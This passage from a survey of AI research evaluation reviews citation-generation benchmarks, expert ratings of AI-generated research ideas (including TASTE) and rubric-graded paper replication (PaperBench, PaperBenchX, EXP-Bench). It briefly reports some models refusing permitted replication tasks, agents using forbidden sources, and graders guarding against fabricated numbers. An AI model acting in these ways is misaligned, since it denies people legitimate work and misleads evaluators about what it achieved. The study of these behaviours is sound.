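| Framing | 0.363 | 0.354 | 1 by definition |
| Writing quality, from a model judge | 0.662 | 0.680 | 0.525 |

Recall and precision unsurprisingly rose, since GPT-5.5 had no wrong papers to choose from, but the other scores hardly moved. Xie and colleagues conclude that models have trouble with where and how to use citations as well as with which papers to cite.

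The evidence for this is fairly good on support, where the published sections score 0.866 and GPT-5.5 scores well below that, but weaker on organisation and framing. The published section scores 1 on those two only because the researchers compare it with itself, and they did not measure how a second expert's version would score. Two competent researchers might well organise the same 20 papers differently, and any role that only one of them used would earn zero. A framing score of 0.354 may be poor, but it is hard to judge without a second expert's score for comparison.

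The prompt also affects the scores. When it stressed grounding each statement in the cited papers, GPT-5.5's support score rose to 0.665 and its framing score to 0.463, again using the authors' references. But the model now cited only 76.8% of those references. Some of the shortfall in the table may therefore come from the prompt rather than the model's ability.

The study also gives good evidence against word overlap as a metric. In one condition, the models wrote a section without a numbered list of candidate references to cite from, so their citation recall was zero by design. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, still got the study's highest ROUGE-L score, 0.173, in this condition. GPT-5.5 scored 0.134 when given all the correct references.

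The model judge's scores for writing quality were also almost unrelated to citation recall, with a rank correlation of 0.02 across the 52 combinations of model, method and search. This is not a fault in the judge, which was told to ignore whether citations were correct, but it means a well-written section can still have poor references.

### Giving credit for citations that the authors left out

Xie and colleagues try to correct for missing but sound citations with a measure called soft recall. For each paper that the authors cited, it takes the most compatible paper that the system cited and awards between 0 and 1 for the match:

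soft recall = (1/|R|) × Σᵣ max₉ s(g, r)

Here r runs over the authors' references, the maximum is over the system's citations g, and s is the compatibility score that a small language model gives to the abstracts of r and g. GPT-5.5 has a recall of 17.5% and a soft recall of 87.9%. For one test paper, it cited none of the authors' references but had a soft recall of 98.4%.

Soft recall is probably too generous. It gives half credit when one abstract neither implies nor contradicts the other, which is true of most pairs of unrelated papers, so a reference list on the wrong subject could score around 50%. A longer list also gives each reference more chances to be matched. In a small check with six graduate students, soft recall matched the majority's choice of the more useful section in 13 of 17 comparisons, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

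Another approach is to check the citations themselves. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) does this as part of a live benchmark, which its designers keep rebuilding with a program that collects recently accepted conference papers and extracts their related-work sections. The first set contained 63 computer-science papers from April to June 2025. Systems received each paper's abstract and could search arXiv, a public archive of research papers, but the researchers removed search results newer than the paper.

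Using new papers guards against contamination. SciConBench, a live test of drawing conclusions from scientific literature, also adds new questions every month. But new papers' reference lists are just as selective as those of old papers, so a sound citation that the authors left out still gets no credit.

Patel and colleagues address that problem through their choice of measures. A model judge picks out the authors' essential references, and they count how many the system found. A model judge also rates the relevance of each cited paper, with no penalty for citations from outside the authors' list. Their "citation precision", unlike the precision described above, is the share of citations whose source supports at least one claim in the sentence. A companion measure gives the share of sentences whose claims are all supported by sources cited there or in a neighbouring sentence. Under these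 measures, the four good papers missing from the list in *Skip What You Know* would count in the system's favour if it described them accurately.

The remaining measures are organisation (how often a model judge prefers the system's section to the published one), coverage of key facts from the published section, and document importance. Document importance compares the median citation count of the system's sources with that of the published section's sources.

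The table gives the results for OpenAI DeepResearch, a commercial research agent, and for one version of DeepScholar-ref, a pipeline that Patel and colleagues built themselves:

| Measure | OpenAI DeepResearch | DeepScholar-ref with GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 | Published section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 85.7% | 69.8% | 50% |
| Key facts covered | 39.2% | 30.7% | 100% |
| Relevance | 62.9% | 61.0% | 58.5% |
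| Essential references found | 18.7% | 15.2% | 100% |
| Document importance | 12.4% | 0.9% | 100% |
| Citations that support their sentence | 39.9% | 94.4% | about 90% |
| Sentences with full support | 13.8% | 89.5% | about 85% |
| Geometric mean | 30.9% | 28.6% | 78.2%, without the two support measures |

OpenAI's agent had the highest overall score, and Patel and colleagues stress that no system exceeded 31%. That maximum depends heavily on the document importance score. The overall score is a geometric mean, the seventh root of the product of the seven scores, so one very low score pulls it down. Without document importance, DeepScholar-ref would have led OpenAI's agent by about 51% to 36%, because it supported what it wrote much better.

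The document importance score is also unstable. In a February 2026 revision, Patel and colleagues added a set of 200 papers from November 2025, covering more than 75 subject areas. A simple search agent using OpenAI's o3 model scored 2.6% for document importance on the first set and 76.3% on the new one, while the share of essential references it found fell from 16.5% to 7.8%. Despite that drop, its overall score on the new set is about 42% under the same seven-score formula, well above the earlier ceiling. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

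The list of essential references is partly a matter of opinion. Doctoral students agreed with the model judge on 65.9% of references, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and the judge recognised only about half of those the students considered important. A separate check found 82% agreement. Asking for fewer references therefore reduces the dependence on the authors' taste but doesn't remove it.

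As in RWGBench, Patel and colleagues tried supplying the right papers. When DeepScholar-ref received all the essential references, it covered 53% of the key facts, up from 31%. Better searching would therefore help a good deal, but the system still left out nearly half of the facts when it probably had the papers containing them.

### How well automatic scores match experts' preferences

Şahinuç and colleagues use 50 papers on language processing and computer vision to test models. They give each model the introductions and abstracts of all the papers it has to cite, so it doesn't have to search for them. Their scoring method, GREP, separates the requirements of any acceptable section from the preferences of a particular author.

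An acceptable section must cite every paper supplied and no others, describe each one faithfully, and state how the new paper differs. The preferences cover the section's length, the space given to each cited paper, and whether the section contrasts the new paper with earlier work in every paragraph or at the end. GREP takes these preferences from the published section, which Şahinuç and colleagues regard as one author's taste rather than the only good answer. Someone with different tastes could change them.

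Sixteen senior doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who had published about 11 papers each on average, took part in a test of whether GREP's evaluations matched experts' judgments. Each expert worked with two models at once over three rounds. In each round, the expert chose the better model on three criteria: the faithfulness of the citations, the positioning of the new paper, and how well the model had followed the expert's feedback. The experts did not see the published section.

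| Scoring method | Field | Faithfulness | Positioning | Following feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREP with OpenAI models | Language processing | 78% | 75% | 69% |
| GREP with OpenAI models | Computer vision | 72% | 72% | 67% |
| GREP with open models | Language processing | 66% | 66% | 67% |
| GREP with open models | Computer vision | 67% | 72% | 67% |
| Three general-purpose judge models | Both | 41–67% | 28–63% | 28–67% |

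Each figure is the share of choices on which the method and the expert agreed. Şahinuç and colleagues attribute GREP's advantage to asking narrow questions, such as whether one sentence fits one paper, and to showing the judge examples of good and bad answers. The study has only 48 choices per criterion, and 18 of those come from the six experts who worked in computer vision. A guesser's score on 18 choices has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so agreement of 67% could easily be luck. The experts did not rate a section's length or the space it gave each paper, so the study does not show whether GREP's scores for those match what experts want.

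Faithfulness was the hardest requirement for the models in GREP's evaluation. The best model, o3-mini, described every cited paper faithfully in only 20% of its first drafts. One unfaithful citation fails the whole section. Sections cited 13.5 papers on average, so a model that described each one faithfully 89% of the time, independently, would produce a fully faithful section about 20% of the time. But a researcher would still have to check every citation to find the unfaithful ones. Feedback rarely helped, and o3-mini's drafts became less faithful over later rounds.

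Every model in GREP's main comparison always stated how the new paper differed from earlier work. This is compatible with the low framing scores in RWGBench because GREP only requires that the statement exist, while RWGBench compares the whole mix of citation roles with the authors'. A model can satisfy GREP by writing "Unlike earlier work, we remove examples during training." Choosing the difference that matters and building the section around it is harder.

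These tests therefore measure retrieval and faithful citation fairly directly, and positioning more roughly. They do not measure whether the new work is worth doing, because the system is given a finished idea and only has to place it among earlier ones. Suppose a system found an old paper showing that the filter in *Skip What You Know* had already been tried and had failed on mislabelled data. This could be the most useful citation of all, since it might have saved the researchers months of work. But a strict comparison of reference lists would count it as an error, because the published section does not cite that paper.

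## Expert judgement: researchers rating ideas and proposals

An untried idea has no published result to compare it with. Before anyone had run the experiments in *Skip What You Know*, researchers who train models themselves were best able to judge whether those experiments were worth running. They know what others have tried, which plans tend to fail in practice, and which results would change anyone's mind. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, conclude that for tasks as important as proposing research "there is no substitute for a large-scale expert evaluation". They say most earlier studies had saved money by using fewer reviewers, shorter ideas or model judges.

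The case is stronger still in AI safety, where some research concerns systems that don't exist yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) give the example of detecting deception by a model. To check a detector, a researcher would need to know what the model believes and intends, which is itself an unsolved problem. They conclude that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth for the tasks that are hardest to verify, but admit that people often disagree, which leaves the ground truth unclear.

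### The 2024 study of idea novelty

Si and colleagues recruited 104 researchers in language processing. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, including 24 who did both. All the ideas were about prompting, or better ways of instructing a language model. Such projects need little hardware, which mattered because Si and colleagues wanted other researchers to be able to carry them out later.

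The competing ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its scaffold searched for relevant papers, generated 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. Reviewers received the top-ranked ideas. Si also picked a second set of AI ideas by hand, to see how good the model's ideas could be with better selection.

To keep reviewers from rating the topic or the prose instead of the idea, Si and colleagues let each human writer choose one of the seven topics and matched each human idea with an AI idea on the same topic. All the proposals followed one template, which ran from a problem statement to a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote them in the same style, and Si checked that the human ones had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the human proposals from the AI ones were right 50% of the time, the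 same as guessing.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the model | AI ideas, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty held up whether the researchers treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The lead was fairly modest, at 0.8 points, compared with a standard deviation of about 1.8 for individual scores. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen review of an AI idea would have a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen review of a human idea about 62% of the time. The AI ideas scored lower on feasibility, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

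*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, notes that the AI ideas were selected from a large number of samples, while each person contributed one idea. Most of the people had also thought of theirs on the spot. On average, they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas, so it was about as good as their usual work. The study therefore compared a model's selected ideas with researchers' typical ones. That comparison is reasonable for someone deciding whether to use such a system, since a model can easily generate thousands of ideas, but it is weaker evidence that models are more original than researchers at their best. Si and colleagues recognised the problem and planned a second comparison, with papers accepted at a leading conference.

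Another difficulty is that reviewers can recognise an old idea only if they know or find the earlier paper. Reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on each review, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to explain why a method was not new. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead told 13 experts to presume plagiarism and search for the source. The experts judged 12 of 50 AI-written research documents to be copied or heavily borrowed, and the researchers who wrote the source papers confirmed each case. Two of the 12 were among the four example proposals that Si and colleagues had published. All 50 documents came from models, so the study doesn't show how many human proposals would fail the same search, but it does suggest that the novelty scores were too high for some of the AI ideas.

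### How little reviewers agree

To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly divided each idea's reviewers into two groups. They used one group's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked these against the other group's scores. The two groups agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A similar calculation gives 66% for the NeurIPS conference and 71.9% for ICLR. Si and colleagues think the gap exists mainly because conference reviewers can see experimental results.

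Later analyses of the same ratings give similar results. According to *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026), two experts gave an idea the same novelty score 19.6% of the time and came within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. This is only slightly more often than chance would produce. Two people who picked scores at random, with the same spread as the real ones, would match about 16% of the time and come within a point about 44% of the time.

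Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, found that the correlation between two halves of the reviewers was only 0.262 for novelty and 0.123 for feasibility. A standard formula shows how much it would help to have more reviewers. If the correlation between two panels is r, the average of k such panels has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where 1 would mean that the average contains no noise. A common target is 0.8. With r = 0.262, reaching it takes about 11 panels, and with r = 0.123 it takes about 29. Each half-panel in the study had only one or two people, so a dependable novelty score for a single idea would need at least 11 reviewers. The ideas in the study had between two and four.

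This disagreement doesn't overturn the main result, because random differences between reviewers largely cancel out over more than a hundred reviews of each kind of idea. The averages can therefore be sound despite unreliable individual scores. The disagreement matters much more to anyone using the scores to pick one idea to work on.

### Averaging over thousands of votes

With enough votes, a benchmark can rank systems even if its voters often disagree. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected over 6,000 votes from 105 computer scientists on ideas from 24 systems: 14 models, and five research agents that each ran on two different models. For each task, every system received the titles and abstracts of a published paper's references, but not the paper itself. An expert in the area then compared two systems' proposals without knowing which systems had written them. The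 expert chose the better one for novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity and overall quality, or declared a tie or that both were bad. "Overall quality" meant which idea the expert would rather spend time and resources on.

The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system i a strength sᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, express the strengths that best fit all the votes. GPT-5.1 came first with 1,294, followed by AI-Researcher, a research agent running on DeepSeek V3.2, with 1,277, and Claude 4.5 Opus with 1,221. On the usual Elo scale, GPT-5.1's 73-point lead over Claude means that it should win about 60% of their contests. It should win about 94% against GPT-4o, an older model rated 830.

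When at least two experts judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time, similar to the rate in the 2024 study. The researchers also report a Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is hard to reconcile with such a low rate of matching votes. But the ranking of systems hardly changed when the researchers repeatedly dropped half the voters at random, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the original. Each system took part in about 500 contests, so luck shifts its share of wins by only about two percentage points, far less than the differences between systems.

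However, more votes don't remove a bias that most voters share. Between systems with similar ratings, experts preferred the longer proposal 55.8% of the time. The ranking adjusted for length had a correlation of 0.84 with the original, so some systems moved noticeably. Length and quality are hard to separate, because a longer proposal may well contain a better experimental plan. The experts also judged novelty without looking anything up, so their votes are open to the problem that Gupta and Pruthi found.

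The votes measure something that hidden-paper tests miss, because systems whose proposals were closer to the published paper did not rank higher (the correlation between closeness and overall quality was −0.04). The rival to *Skip What You Know* that keeps every email could therefore do well in these votes.

### TASTE: finding the cases on which researchers agree

Baig and colleagues tried to improve the expert judgements. Their benchmark tests research taste, the ability to tell which projects are worth pursuing. A model has to predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred.

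Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to each one, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test's designers had not thought of. Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own and kept 45. The model wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering reduced these to three per question, or 135 in total.

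Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. Each first worked alone, giving every proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (the level of a full-time safety researcher) and reporting weak, medium or strong confidence. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues could therefore compare each researcher's preferences with those of two people who had not been part of the same discussion.

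| Preferences | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Final benchmark | 77% |

Agreement across all preferences fell slightly after discussion, but discussion seems to have helped people judge when they had good reason to be confident. This benefit is uncertain because the rise from 59% to 68% is based on only 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after. Averaging two partners' original scores gave 57%, so it did not reproduce any gain from discussion.

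The transcripts help to explain why talking has limited effects. Baig and colleagues had a model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% someone did not know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can clear up problems like these. But 23% came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and 21% from weighting importance, feasibility and novelty differently. With *Skip What You Know*, researchers might disagree about whether the filter would fail on badly labelled data, which an experiment could settle, or about whether saving 40% of the training time matters, which it could not.

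Baig and colleagues raised agreement from 68% to 77% by keeping only pairs in which a researcher had strong confidence in both judgements and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also compared proposals written for different questions, which produced many more pairs. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in such a pair, so they estimated agreement by drawing a score for each proposal separately, sometimes from two different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

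#### What 92 pairs can show

The final benchmark has 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score of the 19 models tested, 60%. For a score p on n independent pairs, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/92) ≈ 0.051

or about 5.1 percentage points. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is 10 points, so Fable 5's underlying accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Halving the margin would take four times as many pairs. The true margin is probably wider, because the 92 pairs reuse just 50 proposals and are not independent.

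Singling out the best of 19 models is also risky, because the highest score among 19 independent guessers would average about 60%. The models' scores averaged 52% with a standard deviation of about five points, which is also what guessing would produce. There is some evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning. But the ranking of the other models is not very informative. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56%, higher than the much stronger Claude Opus 5 at 51%.

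The gap between Fable 5 (60%) and the researchers (77%) is less certain than it looks, because four proposals appear in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs without them, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, a difference that could easily be chance. Fable 5 also did unusually badly on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, getting 31% right. It tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, it scored 47%. Some of its failures therefore reflect a misunderstanding of the task rather than poor taste.

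#### What the filter removes

The filter removes close calls, which limits what a high score on TASTE would show. After discussion, the researchers had expressed 979 strong-confidence preferences between two proposals. Only 166 of these involved a gap of two points or more, and limiting how often a proposal could appear left 92. Close calls are probably the most common kind in practice, since 72% of all the scores the researchers gave were 2 or 3. A model that matched the researchers on TASTE would show that it could tell a clearly better proposal from a clearly worse one, but not that it could choose between two decent ones. On the unfiltered preferences, the researchers themselves agreed only about half the time.

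The filter uses only the labelling researcher's own scores and confidence, not whether anyone else agreed, so it is not circular. However, Baig and colleagues tested its settings on the same data they used to estimate agreement, so the 77% figure may be somewhat too high. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark partly measures how well an AI predicts that person's judgements.

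### What rating ideas one at a time misses

Experts who rate ideas separately would not notice if a model made much the same suggestion for every topic. A proposal to combine two existing methods, for example, might earn seven out of ten each time. In the 2024 study, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, which was an early sign of this problem.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) looked for such patterns across 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably led to it and gave those works' titles and abstracts to nine models, each of which proposed a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then labelled every human and AI idea by the kind of gap it addressed and the kind of method it used, with seven categories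 for each. On a sample of 150 papers, its labels agreed well with the researchers' own.

Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas rested on the claim that separate lines of work needed to be combined, compared with 12% of the published ideas. Between 23% and 39% proposed a synthesis as the method, compared with 5%. Given papers on ordering training examples and papers on wrong labels, a typical model might propose a framework that unifies the two. *Skip What You Know* makes a narrower change, removing some examples from ordinary training. In a closer look at two of the models, 9% of the published ideas replaced one component with another, compared with less than 1% of the models' ideas.

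To measure the overall difference, the researchers used the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

where P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of human and AI ideas in category c. It gives the share of a model's ideas that would have to change category to match the human distribution. For the kind of gap addressed, even the closest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a distance of 0.35. Letting models reason for longer made things worse in both cases tested. With reasoning turned on, the share of one small model's ideas that were about joining up separate work rose from 50% to 71%.

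Some of the difference may come from the set-up. The prompt asked models to find gaps across several papers, which invites ideas about connecting them, although the same preference appeared with other prompts. The human ideas came from thousands of different teams and had been through experiments and peer review. A single research group might also look narrow beside that collection. The comparison still matters if thousands of teams start asking the same few models for ideas. But it doesn't show that the models' ideas are worse, since a field may need more synthesis than its researchers provide.

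### Costs and replies

Expert judgement takes a lot of money and time. Si and colleagues paid $300 for each idea, $25 for each review and five bonuses of $1,000, about $27,000 in total. Producing the 92 pairs in TASTE took researchers about 90 hours, not counting the time spent designing it. Many studies use less expert judgement. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), six experts rated five proposals each, or 30 in all.

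Expert judgement is also slow. The 2024 study took a year. *Ideation Arena* appeared in August 2026 with rankings of models from late 2025 and earlier, and Chen and colleagues say readers should treat the rankings as a snapshot. Adding a system means collecting new votes on its ideas. TASTE avoids this by testing models as judges of a fixed set of proposals, so Baig and colleagues could test 19 models without asking the researchers for anything more. They expect human data to remain necessary in safety research, and recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrow specialities.

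Fashion is harder to deal with, because it can make experts agree for the wrong reasons. In the 2024 study, the overall score correlated at 0.85 with excitement but only 0.10 with feasibility. TASTE drew its ten researchers from one fellowship and one research centre. Its filtering also favoured proposals resembling those already pitched to Anthropic's programme, so a good but unfashionable idea may never have reached the researchers. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may not represent the wider field. Discussion and confidence ratings can't fix this, since people have no reason to discuss an assumption they share.

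Si and colleagues accept that ratings of untested ideas are subjective and call their own study preliminary. They therefore recruited researchers to carry out both the human and the AI ideas in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), and the human ideas then scored higher on many measures.

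## Rubrics applied by model judges: idea generation and paper replication

Two experts asked whether a replication is good may weigh the same strengths and faults quite differently, but they are much more likely to agree on a specific check, such as whether the code removes an email once the model has sorted it correctly. For this reason, rubric designers split the vague question of quality into many small checks, decide in advance how much each one counts, and have a model judge answer them all. Anyone who disputes the score can look up the marks behind it.

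Rubrics also let model judges grade work that experts don't have time to read. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt at replicating an AI paper. A model judge did it for about $66, and its marks matched the experts' closely enough for the paper to call it a reasonable stand-in.

### How PaperBench turns small marks into a score

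PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, asks agents to replicate 20 papers that the ICML conference singled out for presentation in 2024. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but never sees the rubric, and has to write all the code itself. It can search the web but must not look at the authors' code. Starace and colleagues scored 10 of their 646 runs as zero because the agent had used forbidden sources. The agent submits a script that should run every experiment, and the researchers run it on a fresh machine to distinguish real results from numbers the agent typed in.

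The rubric for each paper is a tree whose top requirement is that the agent has replicated the paper's main contributions. The branches split this into narrower requirements, until an expert could check any one of them in less than 15 minutes. These final requirements are called leaves, and there are 8,316 across the 20 papers. A code leaf is met if the code looks correct, an execution leaf if the code ran, and a result leaf if the output agrees with the paper's findings.

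The judge takes one leaf at a time, reads the files most relevant to it, and gives a mark of 1 or 0. Each branch then receives the weighted average of the marks below it:

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is the score of each requirement directly below and wᵢ is its weight. The same calculation continues up to the top of the tree. A small rubric for *Skip What You Know* might look like this:

| Branch and its weight | Leaf | Type | Weight | Mark |
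|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter (3) | The code finds emails that the model sorts correctly and confidently | Code | 1 | 1 |
| | The code removes them after each pass | Code | 1 | 1 |
| Correct labels (4) | The code trains the model with and without the filter | Code | 1 | 1 |
| | Both runs finish and record accuracy and time | Execution | 1 | 1 |
| | Accuracy is the same and the filter saves time | Result | 2 | 0 |
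| Wrong labels (3) | The code mislabels a fifth of the emails | Code | 1 | 1 |
| | Both runs finish and record accuracy | Execution | 1 | 0 |
| | The filter lowers accuracy | Result | 2 | 0 |

The branches score 2/2, 2/4 and 1/4, so the whole attempt scores (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25) / 10 = 57.5%. The agent reproduced neither of the paper's findings. If the last two runs had also finished, but with results that contradicted the paper, the score would have been 65%.

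#### Scores at launch

Starace and colleagues tested models with two scaffolds. BasicAgent lets the model stop at any point, while IterativeAgent makes it work until time runs out and prompts it to take one step at a time. They also recruited eight people who had or were pursuing PhDs in machine learning. Three people attempted to replicate each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. The human scores below cover the three papers on which the best attempt reached 48 hours of work.

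| Attempt | Overall | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 26.0% | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

On the same three papers, o1 scored 26.6%. It led the people at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The human score is the best of three people's, and they were allowed to use AI assistants, so it reflects a good researcher with help rather than an average one working alone.

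Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower with IterativeAgent, at 16.1%, while o1 scored much higher, so which model did better depended on the scaffold, as with CORE-Bench.

#### Scores in 2026

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, ran all 20 papers again in April 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 29.5% with Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. The open model GLM-5 scored 33.7% with the researchers' own scaffold, AiScientist, and 22.6% with BasicAgent. AiScientist divides the work among several agents, which record their plans, failures and results in shared files. Without those files, the score fell by 6.4 points.

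A rise from 26% to 34% in a year looks small next to the progress on other benchmarks. The change of judge may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and the original study used o3-mini, so if GPT-5.4 grades more strictly, the scores would understate the improvement. OpenAI has also released stronger models since then.

PaperBench's requirements are not independent, which weakens Starace and colleagues' argument that having thousands of them makes up for having only 20 papers. If a script crashes at the start, every execution and result requirement that depends on it fails. One paper supplies 1,963 of the 8,316 requirements, though it counts for only a twentieth of the final average. Scores also vary widely between papers, and GPT-5.5's ranged from 1.5% to 57%. AiScientist's lead of 4.3 points over Codex has a standard error of about 2.2 points across the 20 papers, so it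 could just about be chance.

### Credit for work that never reaches the result

Only 566 of PaperBench's leaves, or 7%, test whether a result matches the paper's, although their share of the score can differ because leaves are weighted. Starace and colleagues considered grading results alone, since replicating a paper means matching its results. They added the other leaves so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. On results alone, every model at launch would have scored below 2%, leaving little difference between their scores.

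The disadvantage is that a respectable score can come almost entirely from code that never produced a finding. OpenAI released a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades only the rubric's code items and doesn't run the code. o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48, so plausible code only weakly predicts a successful replication.

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on the result. Each of its 93 tasks asks an agent to reproduce one key experiment from a paper in fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry, biology and robotics, with software that researchers in the field use. The agent sees the published numbers but not the rubric or the permitted margins of error. After the agent finishes, the researchers delete its output, rerun its work without internet access, and grade only what the rerun produces. Programs check units, file formats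 and numerical limits, while GPT-5.6 Sol judges whatever needs scientific interpretation.

The 3,168 criteria fall into three stages. Modelling covers how the experiment is set up, execution covers whether the simulation ran and settled on a stable answer, and validation covers whether the analysed output supports the paper's claim. The partial score is a weighted average of the marks. Wu and colleagues count a task as fully reproduced if it scores above 90%.

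| Model | Partial score | Tasks fully reproduced | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 13 of 93 | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12 of 93 | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.0% | 11 of 93 | 72.1% | 69.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 9 of 93 | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.2% | 7 of 93 | 62.4% | 60.7% | 42.3% |
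| HY3 | 27.5% | 2 of 93 | 36.8% | 40.6% | 19.7% |

Based on these averages, validation seems to account for roughly 60% of the marks, so an agent cannot score highly on set-up alone. On 71 of the tasks, no model achieved a full reproduction. Of the attempts that scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, only 17% scored above 90% overall.

One task concerned an eight-element smartphone antenna. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 both built it in the simulator and obtained several of the secondary measurements, but neither reproduced the paper's main result, how little signal the antenna reflects at its working frequencies. They scored 43.5% and 41.3%, so someone who saw only those totals might think they had replicated nearly half of the finding.

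Fable 5.1 refused 11 of the tasks and Fable 5 refused 13, so their scores partly reflect Opus 5's attempts at those tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked fourth, was also the judge, so it graded its own attempts.

Agents do no better on *PRBench* (2026), which has 30 tasks from physics papers. The best agent scored 34% overall, and no agent reproduced a paper's results from start to finish.

#### Requiring every part to be right

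A benchmark can also count only complete successes. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu et al., 2025) reports both this kind of score and scores with partial credit. Each of its 461 tasks, drawn from 51 AI papers, gives an agent a research question, an outline of the method, and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. A model judge compared each agent's design, implementation and conclusion with the original, and the researchers ran a subset of the agents' code to see whether it worked.

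Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in the OpenHands scaffold, met 35% of the implementation requirements, and 33% of its checked code ran, but only 15% of its implementations were both correct and runnable. The best system, OpenHands with o3-mini, got everything right in 0.5% of tasks. These models date from early 2025 or before.

Kon and colleagues also sorted the failures by stage. In design, agents misclassified experimental variables in 16.1% of cases, for example by holding fixed something the experiment was supposed to vary. In implementation, 39.7% of cases lacked an essential component. In execution, 29.4% had a wrongly configured software environment and 23.8% had script errors. This breakdown is more useful than a single score to someone trying to improve an agent, because a missing software package and a badly designed comparison need different fixes.

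Counting only complete successes can make agents look worse than they are. An average task in EXP-Bench has about 28 requirements. An agent with an independent 80% chance of meeting each one would score 80% on average but complete only 0.2% of such tasks. A single mistaken requirement can also make full marks impossible, and an AI system extracted most of EXP-Bench's requirements, with only a light human check. An agent's ability probably lies somewhere between the two scores.

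### Criteria that follow one paper's route

A rubric written from a paper tends to reward the choices made in that paper. One leaf in PaperBench requires the agent to rescale a number and sort it into 32 bins, as in the original paper. An agent that used 64 bins would fail that leaf even if its final results were the same. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid.

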